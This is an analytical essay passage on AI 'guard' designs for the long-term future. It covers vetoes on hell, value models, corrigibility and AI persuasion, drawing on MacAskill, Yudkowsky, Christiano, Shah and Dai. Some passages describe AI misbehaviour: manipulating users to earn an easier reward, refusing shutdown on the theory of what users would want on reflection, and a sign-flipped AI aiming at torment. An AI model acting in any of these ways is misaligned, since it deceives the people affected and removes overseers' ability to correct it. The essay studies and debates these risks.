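Judging futures also makes the translation harder. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, severe mismatches between their variables make the problem particularly difficult. "Is the diamond in the room?" probably has an equivalent in the AI's model, but "Are these people free?" may have several, possibly with different answers.

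Even a perfect translator would help less with marketing worlds than with siren worlds, because a marketing world may contain nothing hidden. The translator would truthfully report that nobody in a marketing world was in pain. It would report that the residents spent sixteen hours a day showing how happy they were only if the inspector thought to ask.

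## Ruling out hell without identifying utopia

Some people deny premise 4 of the argument about lock-in because they think an AI can rule out a terrible future without knowing what an ideal one would be like. They would accept an AI that allowed a world whose residents spend all day showing how happy they are, as long as it stopped the truly terrible worlds. Such a world would be a sad waste, but nobody in it would have to be in pain.

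### The case for a coarse veto

Suppose the guard blocks any future that involves extreme suffering against people's will, mass killing or slavery, and permits everything else. People who agree about little else condemn these things. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) list what people with different outlooks might call a moral catastrophe today: widespread unbelief for a religious person, sex before marriage for a conservative, the loss of species for an environmentalist, and inequality for a socialist. These complaints barely overlap. But each of these people could hold their view without thinking the present world is worse than human extinction, and probably all of them would think a planet-wide torture camp is worse than extinction.

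A rough test may be enough when the futures it must rule out are far from borderline, just as a doctor can recognise a corpse without a theory of health. An AI can also learn from many real examples of terrible conditions, such as slave ships and death camps, whereas nobody can show it a perfect society.

This veto would give some people nearly everything they want from a guard. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone who wants their own part of the future to be as they like it and asks only that the rest avoid what they find morally repugnant. He and MacAskill think views like this are harder to defend than they first appear, but not hopeless.

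This agreement is weaker across history than among people today. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. If Aristotle's contemporaries had written the veto, it would have allowed slavery. Today's list may have an equally large gap. It covers only people, so it would allow a future full of factory farms, even though Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals may already outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

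### Where the veto runs into trouble

Suppose a company runs ten billion copies of a bookkeeping program. Each copy reports distress when it has too much work, and the company deletes them all every night. This may be the largest atrocity in history if the copies can feel, but it is ordinary bookkeeping if they can't. The guard can't decide whether to veto it without first deciding whether the copies can feel, and people dispute what evidence would settle that. The copies' own reports are weak evidence, because a program that learned to write from human writing would write about distress whether or not it felt any.

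The guard can't simply assume the worst. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the opposite mistake, in which people give digital beings full voting rights. The digital population grows faster than the human one and soon controls most of society. Anyone who thinks human values are distinctively important might think this future had lost almost everything worthwhile. They also warn that biased training of AI advisers could help people adopt the convenient belief that digital beings are mere tools. The guard's own training could be biased in this way if the company that trained it also owns the bookkeepers.

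The ban on slavery is no clearer. Owning a being that can feel may be wrong even if it enjoys its work. But the bookkeepers never chose to enjoy bookkeeping, and it isn't obvious what freeing them would involve.

The words "against people's will" cause a different problem. A regime harsher than the one that engineered contentment could raise children to welcome daily pain as an honour. If the guard accepted their consent, then the more thoroughly the regime had manipulated them, the more likely it would be to pass. If the guard ignored consent, it would also have to object to marathon runners and to women who refuse pain relief in childbirth. So it has to judge how people formed their wishes, which is the problem the theories of ideal reflection ran into.

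The guard also needs a limit on how much severe suffering to allow. No society has been free of severe suffering, so a guard that allowed none would block every future that resembled any known society. A limit of one victim per million people would allow 10,000 victims in a world of 10 billion, and 10 million in a world of 10 trillion. A fixed limit of 10,000 victims would avoid this increase, but it would also allow a world of only 10,000 people, all of them in torment.

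Philosophers have a more careful version of this problem. Let *g* be the amount of good in a future and *b* the amount of bad. Many people think that value has an upper limit, so that each extra good thing adds less than the last. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two ways to apply such a limit, using a function *v* that levels off:

- Count good and bad separately: value = *v*(*g*) + *v*(−*b*)
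- Subtract first: value = *v*(*g* − *b*)

A simple function with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Let *v*(*x*) = 1 − 2^(−*x*) when *x* is positive, and suppose the value of bad things follows the same formula with a minus sign. One unit of good is a happy society around a single star, and one unit of bad is an equally miserable society around a single star. The part of the universe that humanity could affect has about 10^22 stars.

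| Future | Good and bad counted separately | Bad subtracted first |
|---|---|---|
| One happy star | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10^22 happy stars | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but one star is miserable | 0.5 | 1 |
| The same, but ten stars are miserable | 0.001 | 1 |

Ten miserable stars cancel nearly everything good in the rest of the universe under the first rule, but make no visible difference under the second. Now suppose, under the second rule, that a million galaxies of misery are balanced by just enough happy galaxies to make the total zero. Adding one happy star raises the value to 0.5, which is as good as having the one happy star and no misery anywhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill reasonably find this kind of jump strange.

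A guard has to adopt one of these rules or some other rule, and people who all oppose torture will disagree about which. The veto is therefore reliable for the hells people usually imagine, where nearly everyone suffers and nobody doubts that they can feel. It is much less reliable when something terrible happens in a small part of an otherwise excellent civilisation, and a civilisation spread across the stars would have many places where this could happen.

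### What a world without hell could still lose

Even ruling out hell perfectly might leave most of the future's possible value unprotected. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes two ways to improve the future. One is to make humanity more likely to avoid extinction and permanent loss of control this century. The other is to improve the futures in which it avoids both.

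He illustrates their relative size with figures close to his own views. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 per cent, and a future in which humanity survives is on average 10 per cent as good as the best it could realistically achieve. Making survival certain would add 20 per cent × 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80 per cent × 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much.

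On these figures, a pivotal act that ended all danger of extinction would gain the 2 per cent. A guard that then prevented hell would do further good, which the calculation omits because MacAskill mostly sets aside futures worse than extinction. But neither the act nor the guard would secure the 72 per cent.

To show how so much value could go missing, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. No veto on hell would touch this society. Yet it might have made any of several mistakes that its citizens would never notice:

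- It stays in one solar system, when it could have filled billions of galaxies with good lives.
- It bans the most valuable experiences, much as most countries today ban most recreational drugs.
- It lets whoever reaches other stars first keep them, and a few people end up owning nearly everything.
- It uses up its resources quickly, when it could have done far more with them by waiting.
- It makes its first generation's opinions permanent before anyone has thought hard about them.

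Some of these are mistakes only on certain moral views. Someone who wants other stars left as nature reserves would think the first was wise. This supports Moorhouse and MacAskill's point that there is often no safe choice that every reasonable outlook would accept. The last mistake matters most for the two-stage strategy because it is a pleasant lock-in. A good enough veto answers much of the argument about lock-in if "terrible" means full of suffering, but very little of it if "terrible" also includes a permanent loss of nearly all that humanity could have achieved.

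### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that one flaw can remove much of a future's value because that value behaves like several factors multiplied together. A world of happy, free people who are all clones might fall far short, and so might a world of diverse, happy people with no freedom. They compare this with a person who has good friends, money and work, but also severe chronic pain. This person is one problem away from an excellent life, but their wellbeing may be closer to average.

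In their simplest version, each factor gets a random score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. The average score is one half. With five independent factors, the average value of a future is therefore:

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/32, or about 3 per cent.

Three-quarters of futures score below 3.4 per cent, and only about one in a thousand scores above 48 per cent. Because the factors are multiplied, high scores on most of them don't help much if one is very low. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of six factors that score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of only 0.021.

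This toy model shows how good futures could be rare, but it isn't evidence that they are, because its results depend heavily on its assumptions. If no factor could fall below 0.8, the average future with five factors would score 59 per cent. The model also assumes that the factors are independent, but a society that thinks carefully about animals may also think carefully about digital minds. If a single quality set all five scores, without the 0.8 minimum, the average would rise to 17 per cent. About one future in eight would then score above a half, compared with about one in 1,300 when the factors are independent.

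Nobody knows how many factors to count, either. Wellbeing might be one factor or several. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that with hundreds of factors the expected value of the future would be close to zero. Even with ten, the average is only 0.1 per cent. The post concludes that MacAskill may have understated his case for improving the futures in which humanity survives, but one could equally conclude that the model is too sensitive to an arbitrary choice of how many factors to count.

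The same post makes a more serious objection. Multiplying scores between 0 and 1 can never represent a future worse than nothing, but people could easily create one, for instance by spreading suffering wildlife across the universe or by punishing wrongdoers without limit. Allowing negative scores wouldn't fix the model, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive one. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse agrees that the series leaves out negative futures. He says this was to keep the argument focused, and that he and MacAskill don't think such futures are very unlikely.

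So the model can give a rough idea of how much a veto on hell would miss, but not of how much it would save, which depends partly on how much weight suffering gets. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that bad things deserve roughly four to ten times the weight of equally large good things. He also expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, so he currently suspects that pursuing the good is usually the higher priority, though he is far from certain. Someone who gave suffering a thousand times the weight could reasonably prioritize the veto.

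### Which moral views make good futures rare

Moorhouse and MacAskill also have an argument that doesn't depend on the factors. They call a future "mostly great" if it has more than half the value of the best one humanity could realistically hope for. They measure value through gambles, so a future has half the value of the best if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best and extinction. A moral view is "fussy" if it implies that few futures would be mostly great unless people tried harder than they do today to find out what is best and bring it about, and "easygoing" if it implies that many would be even without that extra effort.

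| How value depends on what humanity creates | Are mostly great futures rare? |
|---|---|
| It grows in proportion to resources, without limit | Yes. Nearly all resources must go to nearly the best possible use. |
| It has an upper limit for the universe as a whole | Yes. Humanity's share of the universe is so small that the limit makes little difference. |
| It has a low upper limit for humanity's contribution, with good and bad counted separately | Yes. One miserable star in 10^22 can be too many. |
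| It has a low upper limit for humanity's contribution, with bad subtracted first | Probably not. |

The first view is very demanding. Humanity might be able to reach 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Even an expanding civilisation would miss most of that value if some unusual arrangement of matter produced far more happiness than ordinary lives do.

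Only the last view is easygoing, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it has serious faults besides the sudden jump described earlier. It evaluates the difference humanity makes rather than the state of the universe, so it sometimes prefers one option even when another gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value. It may also favour human extinction, because if there is no limit to how bad a future can be, a small chance of a terrible one can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

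Their survey leaves out much of ordinary morality. It covers only views on which any two futures can be compared and given consistent numbers, and they acknowledge that this is a substantial assumption. The table therefore has no place for the many people who would say that a free society of artists and a free society of monks are both good, but that neither is better and the two aren't exactly equal.

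The strongest evidence against the fussy views may be a comparison made by their own defenders. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10 per cent chance of the best possible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their intuition strongly favours the guaranteed utopia, but they conclude that the intuition is mistaken. A critic could just as well conclude that any theory that ranks the gamble higher is flawed. Moorhouse and MacAskill do note that a person can think a gamble has more value and still think it wrong to take, since it risks other people's lives.

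A low score can also mislead. Moorhouse says in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best might sound barren, but could still be wildly better than the world today, and all the joy in it would be real. Another participant accepts that the best futures are rare, but would rather improve society step by step than aim at a tiny target that it will probably miss. For someone with that preference, a guard that prevented hell and let everything else improve would do most of what a guard should do.

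A future that is rare among the possibilities needn't be unlikely, either. *Better Futures* points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for those arrangements. The long reflection is supposed to provide this kind of aim. One reader of the summary made a similar point and asked whether these questions need answers now, since well-intentioned people with an obedient AI could answer them during a long reflection. The reply was that the questions do matter, but it was still unclear how much anyone could do about them.

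The veto therefore has a reasonable place in the strategy. It would prevent hell while people looked for something much better. But it wouldn't stop them from ending the search too early and making a pleasant, mediocre society permanent.

### An AI that knows what hell is

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, gives a reason to want a guard to know less about terrible futures. He uses "hyperexistential risk" to mean the risk that an AI produces a result worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that engineers should keep an AI's design as far as possible from any design that would produce such a result.

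Suppose an AI contains a complete and correct formula for human values, *V*, and chooses whatever scores highest. An AI that maximised −*V* would choose the worst future possible, and the two designs differ by a single minus sign. A damaged bit of memory might be enough to turn one into the other if the engineers had built the system badly. An AI with cruder goals doesn't have this dangerous neighbour. With invented scores:

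| Future | AI with detailed values | AI with one label for everything bad |
|---|---|---|
| A free society | 60 | 0 |
| Everyone dies | −100 | −100 |
| Everyone lives in torment forever | −10,000 | −100 |

If the signs of the scores flip, the first AI will aim for eternal torment, which now scores 10,000. The second AI scores death and torment equally, so it has no particular reason to keep anyone alive to suffer. Yudkowsky argues that an AI with most simple goals would kill us rather than torture us.

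An AI could be vulnerable to extortion even if it makes no errors. If it is designed to avoid one outcome above all others, anyone who wants to control it knows what to threaten. For example, a faction might threaten to build the worst hell it can unless a guard AI approves its plan.

Yudkowsky considers giving the AI a decoy. Its makers could tell it that the worst possible thing is a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code written on it. If the signs of its values flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, and an extortionist would threaten to print some. He thinks this would fail because the AI could work out that nobody would make the paper unless the AI objected to it, which would give it a reason to remove the objection from any successor it built. A better decoy might be a harmless event that would happen occasionally anyway, given just enough weight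 that the AI would spend a little effort preventing it.

He would prefer that early, limited AIs not represent human values in full, and especially not the parts that identify fates worse than death. An AI could learn from examples that people had labeled "bad" in the same way, whether they involved death or something worse. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that could destroy it. But hell is a much smaller target than extinction, so he thinks engineers can stay well away from it.

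This conflicts directly with the veto. Suppose the AI choosing between the two factory sites believes the northern system has a 5 per cent chance of causing permanent torment and the southern one a 6 per cent chance of killing everyone. If it gave both outcomes the same label, it would build in the north. Most people would surely prefer the south. To choose the south, the AI would need to know that torment is worse than death, which Yudkowsky wants to leave out.

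It is hard to judge how worrying this is. Yudkowsky argues that only a small change separates a good design from a terrible one, but he doesn't estimate how likely that change is. As he notes, a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very close in design to one that gets −34, and nobody worries about that. An AI with all its goals reversed would probably fail its first test by spoiling the burrito it was supposed to make. He still wants to avoid even a tiny chance of a terrible design, because the outcome would be so much worse than extinction.

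Yudkowsky is concerned with what the AI's goals refer to, rather than what it has read about cruelty. A guard with a veto still faces at least part of this problem, because it has to use its idea of hell to decide what to veto.

The danger of reversed values depends on what else the guard can do. An AI that designs futures could start building hell if its values were reversed. A guard that could only approve or refuse other people's proposals could allow hell only if someone proposed it. If all its verdicts were reversed, people would probably notice when it refused the first harmless plan. A fault that reversed only the veto on hell would be harder to notice, since the veto might not be needed for centuries. The guard's makers could test for this fault by proposing a hell from time to time, provided they were certain that nobody would build it if the guard approved.

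## Letting people decide

A guard that only gave people information might not need its own idea of a terrible future. It would tell them what a proposal seemed to lead to, and they would decide whether to pursue it. Shah gave this reply to Armstrong's case of the two AGI designs.

### Asking, and asking how to ask

Shah set out what the AI should do, including what to try if asking didn't settle the matter:

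1. It tells the person about both possibilities and asks which one they want. It helps them decide by giving them true, useful information about the consequences.
2. If it can predict that their answer depends on something like the order of its questions, it asks how they would like it to ask, or how they would like it to help them reflect.
3. If that doesn't work either, it picks at random or takes an average.
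4. If there is no time to ask, it makes its best guess about what they would prefer.

Suppose an engineer has to approve the site for the chip factory. She will choose the south if she first hears about the copied people whose memories fade, and the north if she first hears about the children who can never win an argument with their advisers. An AI that can predict both answers tells her that the order affects her choice and asks how she wants to proceed. She might ask for two written reports, a week to read them and a critic of each system to question. That would be a much better way to decide, and the AI would not need an opinion about whether a copy is the same person.

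But her answer about the method might also depend on how the AI phrases the question. The AI can't build half a factory at each site, so it would eventually have to toss a coin. That loses nothing if a good future is simply one she would want and her wishes don't settle the choice. But it could lose a great deal if there is a moral truth about which future is better, or if the billions of other people affected have clearer wishes than she does.

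Shah didn't expect many cases like this. He thought that when a highly competent AI seems likely to fail because it doesn't know all of human values, the situation usually won't arise, won't matter much, or can be resolved by asking. He gave two examples of failures that the AI could have avoided by asking its user. In one, an AI injects its user with heroin because it predicts that the user will then want more. In the other, an AI guesses that its user would rather stay on Earth than explore space, and acts irreversibly on the guess.

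### Corrigibility

People who keep the decisions for themselves must also be able to change their minds about the AI. Researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it allows this. According to the LessWrong entry *Corrigibility*, a corrigible agent doesn't interfere when people try to correct it or fix mistakes they made in building it, although most goals would give it a reason to interfere. A more strongly corrigible agent would help them, for instance by rebuilding its off-button if someone destroyed it.

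Christiano uses "corrigibility" more broadly. In his 2017 post *Corrigibility*, he asks for an AI that helps him find out whether he built the right AI, avoid unpleasant surprises, clarify what he wants and stay in control of his resources. It would act on his short-term preferences, including his wish that it switch off when he presses the button, and would not need a theory of the best future.

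Christiano argues that corrigibility leaves room for error. Suppose an AI pursues its own estimate of his long-term values and accepts correction only when that serves the estimate. If the estimate is slightly wrong, the AI has a reason to resist him. A corrigible AI that is slightly wrong about his preferences still knows that he wants it to understand them better, so it helps him correct it. Christiano compares the first AI to someone on a balance beam, who could fall at any moment, and the second to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine.

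In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano suggests that a limited AI could help people deliberate without knowing what they should conclude. If a town council left maintenance out of the cost of a bridge, for example, an AI could point this out without having a view on whether the town needs the bridge. It would have to learn a sound version of ideas like "meaningful control", but it wouldn't have to settle questions on which people's intuitions conflict. Christiano admits it isn't clear whether such a modest approach can solve the whole problem, though he thinks it goes further than it first appears to.

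Christiano would also use AI to protect deliberation from competition. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an AI that earns money for them and keeps them safe. They can then spend years working out what they want without falling behind people who spend less time thinking. But they need to talk to each other, and Bob may use the conversation to manipulate Alice. Christiano doesn't think aligned AI solves this, and he isn't sure a clean solution exists. Alice and Bob could think separately for a long time, but they would learn nothing from each other and might not trust each other when they met again.

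Much therefore depends on whether an AI can tell when someone is being misled. Christiano thinks this is fairly easy, because judging whether a given plan would mislead someone is simpler than inventing a plan that would. If an AI is considering an action because the action is manipulative, it should be able to predict that its user will object. Yudkowsky suggested that this only seems easy to humans. Christiano disagreed, and expected people to get plenty of evidence from weaker systems first. He set aside whether the AI's predictions would remain reliable in situations unlike its training.

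An AI might also manipulate people without choosing a plan for that reason. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* considers an AI that gets a reward for achieving whatever goal people agree to. It does best if they agree to the goal that is easiest to score highly on. Suppose it could score 60 by giving people a free society and 90 by engineering them into contentment. It would gain 30 points by persuading them to choose contentment. If the engineers had doubled the scale for the free society, it would gain the same amount by persuading them to choose the free society, so what people came to believe would depend on the engineers' choice of units.

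Christiano's AI would have a reason not to do this, because its users don't want it to steer them. Max Harms, another alignment researcher, doubts that training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences would be enough to make it corrigible. He would make corrigibility its only goal, so that it has no other goal to protect from correction. In an interview recorded in October 2025, he said that essentially nobody had tested this idea in practice.

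### Five hard cases

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about these problems for many years, doubted that asking people would be enough and gave Shah five cases.

Suppose a user's friend sends a new moral argument about a decision the user is about to make. The user's AI suspects that a hostile AI has manipulated the friend and is now trying to manipulate the user. Shah would have the user's AI explain its worry, make sure the user understands the risk, and let them decide whether to read the message. Dai replied that incautious people would then read such messages and be taken over, while cautious people would be cut off from other people's philosophical ideas. To avoid both results, the AI would have to distinguish honest philosophy from philosophy designed to persuade.

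Shah hoped that it could, or that it could at least offer persuasive counterarguments. It might, for example, warn the user that a different letter would have convinced them of the opposite, and ask whether they still wanted to read this one. Dai pointed out that people fall for bad counterarguments too. The AI could give the same warning about an honest letter, and its own counterarguments would be no safer to read. Shah broadly agreed and said they differed mostly about the probabilities. *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) looks for a general account of good reasoning that would let people trust an AI for good reasons rather than because it is persuasive. An AI with such an account might be able to judge the friend's letter, but nobody has yet turned the idea into a reliable test.

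In the next case, a user asks for help to become more faithful to a religion, a cause or a moral code. Shah thought this seemed fine, perhaps with a warning. Dai asked whether Shah was assuming that people can't be wrong about morality, which Dai thought nobody should be certain of. Shah said he wasn't, but he didn't think it would be terrible if a few people locked themselves into bad values while the vast majority did not. Dai expected many more to do it, because loyalty earns status and people copy whoever has it. Shah answered that the opinions that earn status keep changing, so anyone seeking status would want to stay flexible. Dai doubted that most people think so far ahead, and the two never agreed on how many people would do it.

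An assistant that deals with one user at a time would have trouble noticing this danger. A million assistants could each grant a request that seemed harmless and together produce a population of people who could no longer change their minds. To prevent this, an assistant would need to know what other people were asking for, and to distinguish commitments people can break, such as a monk's vow, from irreversible changes to their brains.

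In Dai's third case, a user begins to worry that they are living in a simulation, and that whoever runs it will punish them unless they obey. Shah agreed that the user and the AI should take this threat seriously, but he thought it odd to imagine an AI that could reason about simulations well enough for the threat to work, yet was bad at philosophy. Dai thought an AI could easily have one ability without the other, because estimating how many simulations exist is a mathematical and factual problem, while deciding how much to care about one's simulated copies is a moral one. Shah expected AIs to manage the moral reasoning about as well as people do, and thought it much easier than working out who runs the simulations and what they want. Dai found this plausible, but couldn't see how anyone could be confident enough to stop worrying.

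In the fourth case, which involves bargaining, many AIs merge into one to save costs and give it a weighted average of their goals. Anyone who wants to join must express everything they care about as a formula, and anyone who stays out may fall behind. Shah hoped this wouldn't happen, because no human could write such a formula. He suggested that AIs could instead give each person points, in proportion to their resources, to spend on the choices that mattered most to them. Dai replied that reckless people, or people who think their values are simple, would merge first and might force everyone else to follow. Shah agreed that this was plausible.

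Finally, someone threatens to simulate a vast amount of suffering unless the user hands over most of their resources. Shah hoped laws would stop people carrying out such threats. Dai answered that the police would have to inspect what everyone did on their own computers, which could lead to a kind of totalitarianism, and that rogue states wouldn't agree to it anyway. Shah accepted a good outcome was far from certain. But he thought the example didn't address his original claim, because the user already knows the suffering would be bad but doesn't know how to respond.

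Dai replied that uncertainty about values makes the threat stronger. Someone who was sure that happiness can outweigh suffering could refuse the demand and use the same resources to create more than enough happy people to compensate, but someone who wasn't sure might give in. Shah called this a fair point and agreed that full knowledge of human values could prevent some serious risks that an obedient AI would not prevent.

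### A hundred to one

Dai asked for rough numbers, and Shah gave some he called "very fake". He guessed that misaligned AI was 100 times as likely as AI persuasion to cause an existential catastrophe, if nobody concerned with the long-term future did anything about either. Dai put the ratio between 1 and 5. If the risk from misalignment is 10 per cent, the risk from persuasion is 0.1 per cent by Shah's ratio and 2 to 10 per cent by Dai's.

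Part of the difference may come from what Shah counted. He included only catastrophes that solving the problem of persuasion alone would have prevented. If a badly governed world would have destroyed itself in a war anyway, its failure to cope with persuasion adds nothing to his figure. He also thought that a catastrophe would require people to use AI to persuade, defences to fail, and the damage to be permanent. He could imagine finding 10 to 300 other risks that seemed just as plausible after a similar amount of discussion. His definition lets only one of them be the deciding cause, so they can't all be likely.

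Shah was mainly comparing the value of working on each problem. He thought a piece of alignment work was ten times as likely to address the right problem but also ten times as hard to produce. This left the overall ratio at about 100. He said beforehand that if the exercise came out in favour of persuasion, he would probably distrust the numbers rather than change his mind.

These figures don't measure how well an AI could recognise manipulation. The two-stage strategy also assumes that the limited AI does what its makers intend. Even if Shah's ratio is right, persuasion could be one of the larger dangers left once engineers have dealt with misalignment.

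### Fourteen minutes with a persuasive AI

Shah and Dai were guessing about AI systems that did not yet exist. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since reported four experiments on real systems, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group that chatted with an AI about something neutral.

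| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None required | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research on topics they chose | 4.6 |

Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on which group the human came from. Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their results improved by 1 point, which could have been chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

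The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. It normally sent 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it then did no better or worse than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods, and whether they felt that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

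In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI increased donations by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased them by 7 pence.

Most of the change in attitudes didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero, and neither group had a detectable effect on a new donation. The results therefore don't show whether a persuasive AI could take control of a reflection lasting centuries. People would have time to recover, consult others and hear the opposing case, but they might also talk to the AI repeatedly, and the study didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations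 add up. A permanent decision made straight after a conversation would also remain in force even if the belief that led to it faded.

The study partly supports both sides of the argument. Dai's worry about the friend's letter looks more reasonable now that AI can out-argue world champions and people barely notice its errors. But the researchers found those errors with an automated system that picked out claims and checked them on the web, and an AI assistant could do the same for its user. Fact-checking would help less with moral arguments, which can mislead without containing factual errors. Slowing persuaders down might help there, and a guard could enforce a speed limit without judging anyone's philosophy. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, and unlike them, it could talk to everyone at once.

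### What the AI must still judge

An AI that leaves every verdict on the future to people still has to judge what counts as manipulation, at least in its own conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* explains that people usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but disagree about where it begins. In one of its examples, Irving makes Tonya feel guilty about something she would prefer to do. If what she wants to do is seriously immoral, he may not be manipulating her. To classify this case, an AI would need a view about what is immoral, which is the kind of knowledge that deferring to people was supposed to make unnecessary.

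Byrnes, who proposed the AI that does nothing when in doubt, is looking for a definition of manipulation that would hold up after an AI's concepts change. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he worries that corrigibility won't restrain a ruthless AI if it depends on human desires that the AI can manipulate, though he isn't sure. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* describes an entry that avoids the need for such a definition. It requires people to stay vigilant enough to order a shutdown when they are in danger, and the AI to obey and leave nothing dangerous half-finished. This works only while people stay vigilant. The engineered population would never give the order, and an AI that only waited for the order would have no reason to think anything was wrong.

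Deference also requires informed consent. Medical ethicists widely agree that manipulation makes consent invalid, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they agree much less about which kinds of influence are manipulative. The AI that asks the engineer about the factory can't tell her everything about two possible societies, so it has to choose the facts that would matter to her, and its choice may determine her answer. If it gave her a thousand pages on energy use and one line on fading memories, every word could be true and she would still not understand what she was approving. She can correct some of this by asking questions, but she may not think to ask about everything that matters to her.

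The AI may have to judge even whether its user is still in control. Christiano explained in a discussion with Dai that by control he meant what the user would count as control after reflection, not what they see as control now, since a user often can't tell. He added that if a well-calibrated AI that understood people ever decided not to be corrigible, it should be right on average. Dai objected that an AI might then refuse to shut down because it believed that its user, on reflection, would want it to keep running. Christiano replied that being corrigible isn't the same as satisfying what a user would want on reflection. He meant only that the AI should understand ideas such as "remain in control" and "shut down" as the user would on reflection. The AI would still have to work out what that understanding is, so people would have to place a lot of trust in its judgment, even though its main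 appeal was that they could overrule it.

It also isn't obvious that the engineer should decide. Shah's procedure begins by asking "the human", but billions of people will live with the result. *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* argues that an AI which obeys whoever controls it would be the perfect tool for a dictator, and that the people most willing to seize control of it are the least suitable to have it. To refuse a usurper, the AI needs some idea of legitimate authority. It could recognise a stolen password without much political philosophy, but would find it harder to decide whether a parliament may abolish elections, whether a majority may fix the values of a minority's children, or whether ten billion copies of one man should have ten billion votes. It also can't ask people who haven't been born yet, although the decision may bind them for longer than it binds anyone alive.

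## Keeping the future open during a long reflection

An AI can't ask people who haven't been born yet what they want, but it could try to leave them a choice. A guard built on this idea would enforce a few rules that stop anyone from making any society permanent, without comparing societies. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Charbel Raphael sketched principles that every organisation building superintelligence should sign. They include bans on irreversible lock-in and dangerous concentration of power, a requirement that people can correct the systems, and protection for people's ability to reflect.

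If rules like these worked, premise 3 of the argument about lock-in would be false, because the guard could prevent a terrible lock-in without telling it apart from a good one. But this requires a machine that can apply the rules without a view of what is good.

### Four rules

Suppose the guard blocks any step that people couldn't later undo. Taken literally, this rule would block almost everything, since nobody can undo a birth or a death. A treatment that stopped ageing would be a problem whether the guard allowed it or withheld it. People might find an ageless society very hard to reverse, but the deaths that occurred while the guard withheld the treatment would be irreversible too.

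In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) pointed out that small choices also add up, and within a few decades can produce changes so broad that people could reverse them only at enormous cost. One defender of the long reflection suggested allowing changes that are merely very hard to reverse and forbidding those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Hanson answered that if there is no limit on the cost of reversal, it isn't clear that anything short of total extinction is irreversible. The guard therefore needs such a limit, and somebody has to decide what counts as a cost.

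Engineered contentment could pass even a strict test of reversibility. Technicians might keep a record of everyone's original brain and be able to restore it in an afternoon, but nobody would ever ask them to. To block this future, the guard would also have to consider whether people could still want to go back.

Expiry dates are easier for a machine to enforce. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Its members started to negotiate permanent terms after five years, and these came into force four years later.

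A guard can enforce a 20-year limit on laws without judging their content. But if a law against slavery lapses, slavery becomes legal, and if the ban on unsafe AI lapses, the emergency returns. It would be sensible to exempt both laws, but only because of what they forbid.

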